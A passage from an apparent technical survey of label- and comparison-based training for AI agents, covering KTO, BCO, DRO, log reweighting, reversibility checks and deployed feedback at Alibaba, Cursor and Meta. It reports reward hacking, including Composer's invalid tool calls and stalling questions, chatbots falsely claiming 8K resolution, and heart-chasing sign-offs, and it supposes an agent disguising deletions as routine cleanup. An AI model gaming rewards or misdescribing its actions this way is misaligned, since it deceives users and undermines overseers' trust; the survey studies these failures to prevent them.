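| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 10.1%, 11.5%, 11.5% | 10.0%, 11.2%, 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.8%, 11.5%, 12.2% | 12.7%, 12.7%, 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.5%, 14.9%, 15.5% | 13.4%, 14.2%, 13.8% |

Each of KTO's leads on BigCodeBench Hard is a single problem out of 148. Across all four models and seven benchmarks, the two methods performed about equally, with KTO scoring higher 12 times, DPO scoring higher 8 times, and 8 ties. They are still different methods. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025), which checks the algebra of training methods, reduces DPO and several of its successors to simpler standard forms but classes KTO as irreducible. Developers who have only labels probably lose little by using them, though those who have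 good pairs have little reason to break them up. All of these tests used text or code, where a failed output harms nobody.

### Labels as a classification problem

Jung and colleagues treat training on labels as ordinary classification. Their method, *binary classifier optimization* (BCO), trains the policy so that its own scores separate good outputs from bad ones. If s is β times the log-ratio, the losses are

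−log σ(s − δ) for a good output, and −w × log σ(δ − s) for a bad one.

When w = 1, the losses for a good output and a bad one provably add up to more than the DPO loss for the same two outputs. Lowering the sum therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though nobody compared the outputs. The shift δ, set halfway between the average scores of good and bad outputs, reduces this bound. For a good output with a score of 5 and a bad one with a score of 3, the DPO loss is 0.13. The bound is 3.06 without a shift and 0.63 with δ = 4.

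The weight w corrects for differences between the prompts that get good labels and those that get bad ones, a problem any log of user feedback can have. If a model writes well but codes badly, most of its "good" labels come from writing and most of its "bad" ones from coding. For each prompt, BCO estimates the probability that it came from the good examples and the probability that it came from the bad ones, and w is the ratio of the two. In a simulation of such feedback, a small model trained with neither the shift nor the weight beat GPT-3.5's answers 12.2% of the time. This rose to 13.8% with the shift alone, 14.8% with the weight alone, and 16.2% with both.

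This correction has a serious side effect for an agent with access to a database. If 80% of the labels on deletion tasks are "bad" and the dataset as a whole has equal numbers of good and bad labels, w is 0.25, so each failure counts a quarter as much as a success. An action then breaks even if it is approved at the usual rate for that kind of task, here 20%. BCO compares the agent with its own record on each task even more closely than KTO does, so it gives the least weight to "bad" labels on the tasks where the agent does the most damage.

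### Learning what is usual in each situation

Richemond and colleagues object that KTO uses one reference point for a whole batch of unrelated prompts. Their alternative, *direct reward optimisation* (DRO), trains a second network to estimate the missing constant for each situation. The loss is

½ × [r − V − τ × log(π/π_ref)]²,

where r is the reward from the label, V is the second network's estimate for the situation, and τ does the job of β. One output is enough to calculate it. Without V, the method would need to know how much the adjusted reward varies between outputs for the same prompt, and a single output has no variance.

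V also contains information that the policy does not. In the warranty example, archiving is worth −2 and deleting −5. Suppose the reference model archives half the time and deletes the other half. With τ at 1, DRO's ideal policy archives 95% of the time, just as if it had learned from comparisons. But V is −2.64, a sign to the developer that the agent has no good option here. Adding V to the policy's log-ratio for archiving (0.64) gives archiving's true value of −2, which the developer can compare with the value of doing nothing. The published algorithm outputs only the policy, so the developer would have to save V as well. If the rewards are good/bad labels, V also depends on the rater's threshold.

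An AI judge preferred DRO's answers to KTO's 63.4% of the time with a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter model. DRO had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from graded rewards, while KTO received only whether each reward was above the batch average. A test within DRO better isolates the effect of the reference point. When the researchers used one value of V per batch, as KTO does with z0, DRO's win rate against the untrained model fell from 76.6% to 72.1%.

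DRO treats a whole response as a single action. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) points out that any rewards for individual steps must be added up, which discards the information about which step earned each reward. Standard KTO has the same limitation. If an agent runs 20 harmless queries and one disastrous deletion, a "bad" label on the whole run makes all 21 steps less likely.

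Nechnech and colleagues addressed this by testing and labelling each function in a program separately, as well as labelling the whole program. The faults were usually in the functions labelled "bad". Replacing those functions with correct versions repaired 74.9% of failed programs, compared with 32.9% when the same number of functions was replaced at random. Adding these labels to KTO raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average score on BigCodeBench Hard from 11.3% to 12.8% over three runs. The labels had to come from running the code. Training on labels from GPT-5.4 mini made the results worse, and those labels matched the test results for 94% of faulty functions but only 52% of correct ones.

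### A good/bad classifier as the reward

A developer can also train a separate model to predict the label and then reward the policy for high predictions. The usual objective is

average of R(output) − β × (distance from the reference model),

where R is the predicted chance of a "good" label. *Policy gradient* methods improve it by letting the policy act, then raising the probability of each action in proportion to its reward. Unlike KTO, this approach can score outputs that no person has labelled.

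Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model at Meta using the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's answer. They trained a classifier on a million answers to predict hearts, and combined its predictions with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. At each step, the model wrote four answers and learned from the best one, rather than being trained with a plain policy gradient. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with no weight on hearts.

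The dataset labels answers without a heart as "bad". Only about 0.1% of answers receive a heart, and the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training data. That multiplies the odds of a heart by 111, so a prediction of 50% corresponds to a true chance of about 0.9%. The predictions can still rank answers, but they can't serve as the p in a rule for when to act until someone reverses the adjustment. The classifier also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give refusals hearts. When the reward for hearts was too strong, the model began to end its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

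### Learning from logged actions

Jackson and colleagues explain that a policy gradient is also correct only if the actions come from the policy being updated. After every update, Cursor therefore deploys the new model to users and collects new acceptances and rejections, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Rejecting a code suggestion takes a programmer only a moment, but an agent that deletes records would have to delete more of them after each update to get new labels. Its developer will therefore want to learn from the existing log instead.

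The standard correction is to reweight the log. If the old policy took an action with probability μ and the new one would take it with probability π, each logged example of that action counts π/μ times. The estimated quality of the new policy is

(1/n) × sum of (π/μ) × reward over the n logged actions.

Suppose the old agent deleted records in 900 of 1,000 cases and archived them in the other 100. Raters labeled 60% of the deletions and 90% of the archivings good. If a "good" label counts as 1 and a "bad" one as 0, the old agent averaged 0.63. A proposed new agent would archive 80% of the time, so each logged archiving gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each deletion a weight of 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. The estimate for the new agent is (90 × 8 + 540 × 0.22) / 1,000 = 0.84. This is correct if the cases were alike, and it doesn't require running the new agent on the database.

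This reweighting makes the estimate noisier. The 100 archivings carry most of the weight, so the 1,000 labels give an estimate only about as precise as 155 equally weighted ones would. If the old agent had archived in 10 cases instead of 100, each would count 80 times, and the whole log would be equivalent to about 16 labels. Long trajectories make this much worse because the ratios multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old agent to take each of ten logged steps, that trajectory counts 1,024 times. Richemond and colleagues chose a method without these ratios partly because the ratios vary so much.

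Reweighting fails completely when the old policy never took an action that the new policy would take. If the old agent deleted the records all 1,000 times, the log contains no archivings to reweight. The formula adds up only the deletions, each counted 0.2 times, and gives 0.12, against 0.60 for the old agent. This treats the 80% of cases in which the new agent would archive as if they earned 0, the reward for a "bad" label. If the developer had coded "good" as 0 and "bad" as −1, the estimate would have been −0.08, against −0.40 for the old agent, and the new agent would have looked nearly perfect. Whether archiving looks better or worse than deleting therefore depends on which label the developer codes as 0.

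Methods that don't calculate ratios still depend on what the log contains. DRO's guarantee of a unique best policy holds only if the old policy could produce the same outputs as the reference model. KTO can use any labelled trajectory, including one from a different model. But when Nechnech and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder with KTO on programs written by a Qwen model instead of its own, its score on LiveCodeBench fell from 12.7% to 11.2%, while its scores on two easier benchmarks rose slightly.

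A log can cover more actions if the old policy sometimes chooses at random and records the probability of each choice. A website can test a new advertisement this way by showing it to a small share of its visitors. An agent that usually archives customers' records would have to permanently delete some of them to learn whether deletion was the right choice.

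## Ways to obtain a comparison when the alternative cannot be run

A developer who will not delete customers' records as an experiment can still obtain a comparison by replacing the missing outcome with a forecast, a test on a copy of the database, a trained model's prediction, the result of another episode, or a person's correction of what the agent did. All five produce ordinary pairwise comparisons, but sometimes one side wins for reasons unrelated to the choice of action.

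### Comparing plans before any of them runs

The simplest substitute is to compare the agent's proposals before it acts. The agent drafts several actions for the same situation, the rater picks the best, and the agent executes it. The options can include doing nothing, as a baseline. But the rater's choice is only right if she foresees the consequences that matter. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, so people seem to use this choice when they have it.

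The agent usually writes the descriptions of its own plans, which lets it influence the rater's forecast. *RLHS* tested this with chatbots that advised simulated shoppers. When a chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so the shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. An agent that needs approval for its plans could learn to describe a permanent deletion as routine cleanup.

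A trained model can compare the options in place of a person. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, first studied how agents fail at long tasks. At 49% of decision points, the tool that the agent ranked higher had a lower success rate than an alternative in the same context. Going back one step failed to rescue 95% of failed attempts, and going back four steps failed to rescue 76%. They therefore trained a model to estimate, before each tool call, the chance that the whole task will succeed if the agent makes that call. The agent proposes several tool calls, the model multiplies each estimate by its confidence in that estimate, and the agent makes the call with the highest product.

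A log contains only the tool calls that agents made, so Li and colleagues collected pairs from three sources. They matched logged attempts that had reached a similar point and then used different tools. They built a simulator from the order in which past agents had used tools. They had a language model predict the next few steps after each of two calls and judge whether the task would succeed. They discarded pairs for which the model's repeated judgements were inconsistent. Across three benchmarks and two small models, their agents completed 9.9 percentage points more tasks on average than the strongest earlier method.

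These estimates cover only whether the task succeeds. If the task is to clear out old records, deleting them counts as a success whatever else it destroys. The selection rule always picks one of the proposed calls, even if all of them are bad. A developer using this method for irreversible actions would have to add a penalty for harm and a minimum score that a call must reach before the agent runs it.

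### Branching from a saved state

A developer who can copy the agent's environment can run each action in its own copy and have the rater compare the results. This comparison is sound if the copies include everything that matters.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used branching to train agents without labels or rewards. The agent tried several actions of its own at each state in recordings of experts doing a task, and the researchers saved what happened next, such as an error message after an invalid date. In one method, the model learned to predict the next state from the action. In another, it used the results of its own action and the expert's to write an explanation of why the expert's was better, then trained on the explanation together with the expert's action.

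Both methods beat plain imitation of the expert on all eight benchmarks with all three models tested. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 47.3% to 58.6% with the first method and 58.2% with the second. But wrong actions in these test environments harm nobody. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most real environments for language agents lack reliable simulators and standard ways to reset. Their branches are also only one step long, so a branch for a database would record "4,000 rows deleted" but not the auditor's request in April.

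If an agent runs one action, undoes it and then runs the other, leftovers from the first action can affect the second. Running the actions in separate copies avoids this. Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo procedures. In Git, which tracks versions of code, the standard way to undo a commit normally restored everything they measured, but if a merge was in progress, it lost the markers that record the merge. In the database program SQLite, creating a table with automatic numbering and then removing it left an extra internal table behind. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

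Files and databases are easy to copy, but people and outside services are not. A copy of a company's mail server can't show whether a customer would read an email and complain. Some tests use a language model to play the customer, but the rater then sees a predicted reaction instead of a real one.

Making a copy also changes the action under study. If the company keeps a copy of its customer table, deleting the original is no longer permanent. This is usually welcome, but if the company is legally required to erase the records, it must erase the copy too.

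### Predicting the outcome that did not happen

A *world model* predicts how an environment will respond to an action. A developer can use one to predict the outcome of the alternative that could not be run and show the rater this prediction alongside the real outcome, or use it to predict both outcomes.

*RLHS* used a world model to fix the shopping chatbots. After each conversation, the model simulated what the shopper would buy and whether it would meet her needs, and the rater saw this result before judging. Satisfaction and real value then rose together, and the chatbot told the shopper that no television had 8K resolution. The paper argues that even an inaccurate world model can help, provided that its predictions don't depend on what the chatbot tells the shopper, because the chatbot then gains nothing by exaggerating. The test was easy, though, because the simulation could check each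 purchase against a table of product features, and no such table exists for the consequences of a deletion.

Comparing two predicted outcomes can be safer than comparing a predicted outcome with a real one, because an error that affects both predictions equally cancels out. In the warranty example, archiving the records is worth −2 and deleting them is worth −5. Suppose a world model overestimates every outcome by 4 points. If it predicts both outcomes, the rater compares 2 for archiving with −1 for deletion and correctly prefers archiving 95% of the time. If the agent has really archived the records and the model predicts only the deletion, the rater compares −2 for archiving with −1 for deletion and wrongly prefers deletion 73% of the time.

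Errors that vary at random make close comparisons unreliable. On one benchmark, Li and colleagues' model misjudged the difference between two calls' chances of success by 0.21 on average. If these errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the resulting labels are wrong this often:

| True difference in the chance of success | Wrong winner |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 3% |

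These percentages are approximate, because the "true" differences in the test were themselves estimates.

Systematic errors are worse, because collecting more pairs does not remove them. Li and colleagues' simulator randomly samples a reliability score for each step from one tool to the next, based on how often past agents took that step. Suppose that after listing inactive records, past agents deleted them 90 times and archived them 10 times. With a smoothing constant of 1, the simulator would on average rate deletion 89% reliable and archiving 17%. Deletion would usually win the comparison merely because past agents chose it more often.

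The researchers call these values synthetic and give the simulated pairs less weight later in training. But removing those pairs lowered task success from 49.7% to 38.6%, more than any other change they tried. The pairs may mainly teach the model how to compare sequences of steps, and the other two sources may teach it facts about particular tools.

### Comparing episodes that began differently

A rater can also compare two finished episodes. This works even for permanent actions, because nobody has to run anything again. Christiano and colleagues paired their clips this way.

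An easy starting situation can make a bad action look good. Suppose one agent deletes records from a tidy database that has a complete paper archive, and another archives records from a disorganized database. The table gives separate scores for each agent's starting situation and for what its action added.

| | Bad action, easy start | Good action, hard start |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the starting state | +8 | 0 |
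| Effect of the action | −3 | +2 |
| Result that the rater sees | 5 | 2 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who compares the results prefers the bad action 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling contractors who judged Atari games to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and consider only what happened in the clip. Raters can do this in a game whose rules they know, but a manager who sees two database logs may not realise that one company had a paper archive.

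A reward model that observes the starting state could in principle learn that easy starts lead to better results whatever the agent does, but it would need examples of both actions from both easy and hard starts. Christiano and colleagues' agents kept generating new clips from many situations, which may be why their method worked. An agent that has only deleted records from tidy databases does not provide that variety.

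It therefore matters how the agent came to take each action. Suppose the value of the starting state varies between companies with a standard deviation of 4. If each company gets its action at random, the good action produces the better result in 81% of pairs, so a large number of pairs points to the right answer. If the agent instead tends to take the bad action at companies that start 8 points ahead, the good action produces the better result in only 30% of pairs, and more data would make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

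Matching similar episodes reduces the problem. Li and colleagues grouped logged attempts by task, tools already used and summaries of recent results, then compared how often each choice of next tool led to success. The comparison is fair if the groups capture everything that influenced both the choice of tool and the result. If past agents archived only when they noticed something suspicious that the summaries leave out, archiving will still look worse than it is.

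Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed changing the model of how people compare. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person prefers the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues assume that she prefers the one with less *regret*, which is how far the agent's actions fell short of the best available ones:

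regret = sum over steps of [value of acting optimally from this state − value of the action taken].

If the best action would have added 2 points in either database, acting optimally from the easy start is worth 10. The bad action led to 5, so its regret is 5. The good action was the best available from the hard start, so its regret is 0. The regret model predicts that the rater will prefer the good action 99% of the time. It also accounts for luck, because it uses an action's average value rather than its actual result. For example, buying a lottery ticket that costs more than it pays on average is a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

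Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short routes taken by a delivery van on a grid. The regret model assigned a typical probability of 57% to the answers people chose, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing. The improvement is modest, but the reward functions learned with the regret model also tended to produce better driving. The experiment supports the idea that people consider where a route begins and ends. Because the same move always had the same result, it did not test whether people ignore luck, and outcome bias suggests that they often don't.

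The regret model also assumes that the rater can recognise the best action, which is hard in an unfamiliar database. *SP3O* (2026) assumes only that she understands how the agent she is judging would continue. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply regret to language models and point out that a preference between two unfinished attempts can reverse if the rater imagines a worse ending. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), summed rewards remain appealing because they make a reward function easier to learn.

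An action can have low regret and still not be worth taking. If the only options were to archive or delete the warranty records, archiving would have zero regret even though it does harm. Adding the options to ask or do nothing raises its regret to 3.

### Treating a correction as the winner

When a person changes what an agent did, the developer can record the corrected version as the winner and the original as the loser. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, model this as a Bradley–Terry comparison, with an added parameter for how reliably the person chooses the better trajectory. An emergency stop fits the same model, with the halted trajectory preferred to the one in which the agent carries on. Unlike most corrections, a stop compares carrying on with doing nothing further. But if the manager stops a deletion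 halfway, doing nothing further leaves 2,000 records missing.

How much a developer can learn from a correction depends on how many corrections she has. In a small simulated task, Larian and colleagues measured how far each kind of feedback narrowed down the possible reward functions. With only five pieces of feedback, full demonstrations narrowed them most, because each one implies that the person preferred her actions to many others. A correction rules out fewer reward functions because it implies a preference over only one alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons of freely chosen trajectories were best and corrections came second. Emergency stops narrowed the possibilities least in both cases.

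A correction provides a real alternative to the agent's action only if it is made before the action is carried out. If the manager edits a delete command before it runs, the original and the correction start from the same state. If she rebuilds the records from paper invoices after the deletion, she is repairing the damage. The resulting comparison shows that deleting and rebuilding is better than deleting alone, but not whether the agent should have archived the records instead of deleting them.

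The person's version also has to be better than the agent's. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes earlier work that assumed human trajectories were always better. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model with DPO on pairs that always labeled the expert's action as better, it reached 53.1% on WebShop, which was better than imitation but worse than both of their own methods. Training then collapsed within tens of steps. They also noticed that when the agent tried many alternatives, some of them led to success too, so labels that treat those alternatives as failures are wrong.

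A manager may likewise replace one good archive with another because she prefers a different folder name. The developer can separate such cases from corrections of real mistakes by asking her to label the agent's original action as well. She would label it "bad" if the agent should not have taken it and "good" if her correction was only a matter of taste.

### Finding out which actions can be undone

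A developer has to know which actions can be undone before deciding which ones an agent may try out. The simplest source is the tool's documentation. Tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to software, can carry hints that they only read data or may destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their five levels and compared them with their own draft grades. The two matched for 363 of 481 tools, while the hints were more severe for 85 and less severe for 33. There is no hint for actions that can be compensated for, so none of the 13 comparable tools in that class matched.

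A tool's name also isn't enough to tell whether an action can be undone, because the effect depends on how the agent uses the tool. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier therefore lowers a tool's grade only for specific, recognised uses and treats unknown tools as irreversible.

Before each action, the program in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the action can be undone. It searches a set of handwritten rules for steps that would undo the action, and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse can score close to 1, a compensating step such as a refund minus a fee scores less, and an effect on the outside world scores 0. A sequence gets the lowest score of any of its steps, and the program blocks anything below 0.8. If an agent plans to archive records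 and then email the customers, the email reduces the plan's score to 0.

This caution can make agents worse at their tasks. In simulated customer service, the check improved average task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. The largest gain was 0.18 points, for a small model handling airline bookings, and the largest loss was 0.24, for a bigger model in retail. The scores measured how well agents completed tasks, not how much harm the check prevented, so the check could be worth having even where scores fell.

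An agent can also learn reversibility from experience. In the method of Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, the program gives the agent a fixed number of steps after each action to get back to the earlier state. It records y = 1 if the agent returns in time and y = 0 if it doesn't, and updates its estimate Φ of the chance of returning:

new Φ = (1 − α) × old Φ + α × y.

The agent loses some reward for actions with a low Φ, and the program returns it to the previous state if an action turns out much worse than expected. This cut falls by more than 99.8% in a simple game where a wrong step leads off a cliff, and illegal actions by at least 99.9% in a taxi game.

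The rollback produced most of these gains, and it works only where software can restore the earlier state. Learning Φ also requires the agent to repeat permanent actions. If Φ starts at 50% and α is 0.1, the agent must delete ten sets of records before the estimate falls to 17%. A busy database never returns to exactly the same state, so the method could classify harmless actions as irreversible.

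*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tests reversibility directly in simulated robot tasks. The program saves the state, tries various ways to get back to a normal starting point, and then restores the saved state. If every attempt fails, it labels the state irreversible. Because the search can miss a way back, these labels are better understood as an upper bound on irreversibility, although the paper calls them a lower bound.

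The benchmark also has a setting that makes mistakes harder to undo without making the goal harder to reach. In one task, a robot arm moves an object on a table, and raising the setting puts the target closer to the edge. Robots that trained without resets got permanently stuck in 10% of test runs at the lowest setting and 95% at the highest. Those that trained with regular resets never got stuck. When the researchers added a shelf below the edge, objects left the table just as often, but the robots could reach them and never got stuck. This is strong evidence that irreversibility caused the failures. Agents using Sorstkins and colleagues' method, which Shaik and Venkataraman included in a simpler navigation task, also got stuck more often as the setting increased.

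Predicting that an action is irreversible does not always make the damage preventable. In the table task, a trained detector distinguished recoverable states from unrecoverable ones almost perfectly. At a setting where 95% of runs ended with the robot stuck, a safety system that used the detector made no difference, because the object was already sliding and the arm could not get in front of it. A database agent is usually in a better position because it can wait before sending a command.

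Asking a general-purpose model whether a state can be recovered may not work. Shaik and Venkataraman tested this with camera images of robots, and the answers from Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model from 2024, were barely better than guessing. A simple classifier trained on the same model's internal features did very well, but such classifiers did not transfer between very different tasks. Newer models may answer better, and results from robot images are weak evidence about how well a model would judge database commands.

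A company can adapt the save-and-restore test by running each of its tools on a copy of its systems and having staff try to reverse the result. If they can't, the company can change the tool, for example by making a delete command keep records in a recycle bin for 30 days. Zhai and colleagues argue that changing the tool is the only way to make an action easier to undo, because a better model or prompt doesn't make a deletion any less permanent.

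### Five comparisons for 4,000 customer records

Suppose the agent runs a read-only query before it proposes anything and finds that 310 of the 4,000 inactive customers are still under warranty. It shows the manager four plans to rank: deleting the records, archiving them, asking her about the warranties, and leaving everything alone. She ranks asking about the warranties first and deletion last. Her ranking covers every option, but it depends on what she thinks of that morning, which doesn't include the auditor.

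The developer then makes two copies of the database, deletes the records in one and archives them in the other, and repeats the service desk's searches from the previous month on both. Some searches fail in the first copy, while in the second the same records take a few minutes to retrieve. This comparison accurately shows the effect on searches, but not how a customer would react to hearing that the company has lost her warranty.

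A world model can estimate whether anyone will need the records next year. If each record has a 0.05% chance of being needed, independently of the others, the company has an 86% chance of needing at least one. If the model instead estimates the chance for each record at 0.01%, its estimate of the chance of needing at least one falls to 33%. A manager who would accept a risk of up to 50% would then delete the records because of an error of 0.04 percentage points per record.

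One sister company deleted its old records last year and had no complaints, while another archived its own and had complaints for months. These episodes also seem to favour deletion, but the first company had little to lose because it had scanned all its invoices into a separate system. The regret model would compare each company's result with the best that company could have achieved, which requires someone to know about the scans.

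The manager edits the agent's delete command so that it archives every record except the 310 under warranty, and the agent runs the edited version. The developer records a preference for the edited command over the original, given the same starting state. The manager also labels the original command "bad", because the agent could not learn from the comparison alone that deleting the records was unacceptable.

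## What deployed agents are trained on, and how the feedback fails

People who use a deployed agent react to its work by complaining, undoing a change, adding a heart or moving on to the next task. Few rank its plans for the developer. Alibaba, Cursor and Meta have all turned reactions like these into training signals. Each signal applies to a single piece of behaviour, because each user saw only one. Before training on these reactions, the developer has to decide what an ambiguous reply means, which examples to discard and what to record when the user says nothing.

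### Labels inferred from the user's next message

For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team collected 125,528 trajectories from senior software engineers who used a coding assistant in their daily work. These contained 535,737 rounds, each with one user message and the assistant's full response. An AI judge labeled every user message as positive, negative or neutral feedback on the previous response. It had to cite the user's own words and choose "neutral" when in doubt. "Start over" is negative, but "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" is neutral because the user is only moving on.

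The opening rounds contain no verdict because the user is stating the task. In the remaining rounds, 76.6% of the messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The judge was highly confident about 81.8% of the negative labels but only 18.7% of the neutral ones. Satisfied users usually ask for the next thing without saying so.

The assistant's approval rate therefore depends on how the developer counts neutral rounds. It is 15% if the developer ignores them, 80% if they count as approval and 3.5% if they count as disapproval.

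The judge also recorded whether each user's verdict was reasonable. In one example from its instructions, the assistant writes a function that never stops calling itself, and the user reads only the first line and says it looks fine. The judge should label this verdict positive but unreasonable, so that nobody trains on it as a good example. The judge found 98.9% of verdicts reasonable, but this is not an independent check, because the same model had interpreted the verdicts. It also saw only summaries of the assistant's tool calls, and a destructive command may leave no trace outside those calls.

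The team then trained a model with Span-KTO, which applies KTO to each response in a conversation instead of to the whole conversation. A *span* is everything the assistant produced for one request. Its score is the sum of the log-ratios of all its tokens (words or parts of words), and the reference point z is a running average:

new z = α × old z + (1 − α) × average span score in the latest batch.

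Span-KTO treats positive and negative spans as KTO treats good and bad outputs. The model learns neutral spans by ordinary imitation, which makes them more likely. Suppose an agent archives some records, and the manager says "great". It then renames a column, and she moves on. Then it deletes a log, and she objects. Span-KTO discourages only the deletion. But if she had not noticed the deletion, her reply would have been neutral, and the model would have learned to repeat the deletion.

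Two simpler methods used the same labels to change how much the model imitated each span. The table gives average scores on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real bugs in software projects.

| Training method | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Imitate every span equally | 41.8% |
| Drop negative spans | 37.2% |
| Imitate negative spans at half weight | 35.1% |
| Imitate negative spans at 80% weight | 44.4% |
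| Span-KTO | 47.8% |

Dropping the negative spans made the model worse, probably because a response that draws a complaint can still contain many sensible steps. Giving those spans half weight did even worse than dropping them, so some of the differences may be chance. On SWE-bench Verified, the best-known version of SWE-bench, Span-KTO raised the score to 59.8%, from 54.2% with plain imitation. On Aone-bench, an internal test, it raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%.

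Negative spans outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one, but giving them less weight lowered the average score. In shorter runs, the score was 42.2% with a weight of 1 on each negative span, 41.3% with 0.6 and 40.5% with 0.3. The usual advice for KTO would be to cut that weight to about a sixth to balance the two kinds of label. Developers may not need to do this when each label covers a single response, although the team didn't test weights above 1.

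The study doesn't show whether labels work better than comparisons. The judge found 9,253 cases in which the user rejected one response and accepted a later correction, but the team didn't train a model on these pairs. The pairs would also have had the usual weakness of corrections made after the fact.

### When an agent learns to avoid being judged

Cursor trains its Tab model on accepted and rejected suggestions. It also uses live user reactions to train Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which Cursor records how users respond to the current version, converts the responses into rewards, updates the weights, checks the new version for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the rewards are for the behaviour of the version that Cursor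 is updating.

In a live test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable these modest gains are.

One way Composer learned to avoid bad rewards was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, such as a badly formed command to read a file, so these examples could never earn a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes real attempts less likely and invalid calls more likely, even though the invalid calls never appear in the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

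The second problem was that Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since the reward function never punished code that it hadn't written. If asking a question earns v instead of 0, the rule for when an agent should act becomes

p > (b + v) / (a + b),

where p is the chance that the edit is good, a the reward if it is and b the penalty if it isn't.

Cursor has not published its reward function, so the values in this table are invented.

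| Good edit | Bad edit | Asking | The agent edits when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.4 | 30% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0 | 83% |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 100% |

The first row describes a user for whom an unnecessary question is 40% as bad as a bad edit. If the developer gives questions a value of 0, the agent asks about every edit with a 30–50% chance of being good, although this user would rather it made them. It still makes the edits it is confident about. Jackson and colleagues say that in Composer's case the incentive never reversed, and that editing would have fallen sharply if they had not intervened. The last row shows one reward that would have this effect. Good edits earn nothing, so even an edit that is certain to be good is no better than a question.

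Cursor noticed the decline by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward function to stop the decline. Encouraging an agent to act is fairly safe when a programmer can undo a bad edit. For a permanent deletion, the penalty for asking should hardly matter. When b is 99 times a, a penalty of 0.4a per question lowers the required confidence only from 99% to 98.6%. If a developer reused the rewards from the first row, the agent would delete records when it was 31% sure.

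### Training on hearts

At Meta, Han and colleagues chose the heart emoji as their signal partly because it predicted whether people kept using the chatbot. When the share of answers with hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may be more likely to give hearts.

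They compared three models, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live use | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% gain amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The model with the highest weight on hearts also included "bye" in about 2,080 more answers per 100,000. In the training data, such answers were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. If that was still true, the extra goodbyes account for about two of the 28 hearts. Most of the gain probably came from a general change in tone, which Han and colleagues describe as more positive and bubbly.

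Both models trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. People tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, and a question keeps the conversation going. Meta's reward discouraged questions too much, the opposite of the problem with Cursor's. An agent trained on hearts could learn not to ask about the warranties before it clears out the records.

Han and colleagues also tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single labelled answers instead of pairs. They took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. The lack of pairs may therefore have done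 less harm at Meta than the decision to predict hearts.

### Silence is not a verdict

Meta labeled every answer without a heart as bad in its dataset, although the user may not bother with hearts. The Qwen team used a judge that labeled most responses users didn't comment on as neutral, then trained the model to imitate those responses, which treats them as mildly good.

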